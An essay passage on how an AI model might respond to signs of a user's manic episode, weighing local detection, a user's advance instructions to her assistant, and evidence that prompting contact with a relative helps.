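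The main drawback of a purely local system for detection is that only the user sees the alarm. The nurse feels wonderful during her manic week and may swipe away a notice that her sleep looks unusual. The phone could flag the week as unusual to the assistant without sending the figures, so that the assistant could answer more carefully, but the provider would then have received health information. A local system is also hard to improve because nobody learns how often its alarms are right.

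The nurse could also decide in advance what her assistant should do. In some places, psychiatric patients can write instructions while they are well about how they want to be treated if they become ill. She could give her assistant similar instructions: "If I write after 2 a.m. on four nights in one week and I'm not on night shifts, ask me about my sleep. Don't help me resign or borrow money that week. If it goes on for a second week, message my sister."

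By giving such an instruction, she explicitly consents and limits what the provider may do. She also knows from experience what a run of late nights means for her, which statistics can't show. But the instruction covers only the patterns she has thought of. It would do nothing for a first episode, and little for a depression that begins with silence if her last one began with long, tearful messages.

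It also has to hold up when she objects. If she can cancel it instantly, she may do so in the week she wrote it for. If cancellation takes two days, the assistant will sometimes overrule a healthy adult who has a deadline and is tired of being asked about her sleep. Two days of unwanted questions are easy to justify, but it is harder to justify withholding help with a resignation letter for that long, particularly if she has a better job waiting.

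Some evidence supports naming a sister instead of a helpline. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbot more often suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting anyone. People with close friends may get the first kind of suggestion more often, which could explain the difference. The nurse should also ask her sister first, since a 3 a.m. message from a chatbot would be hard on anyone who wasn't expecting it.
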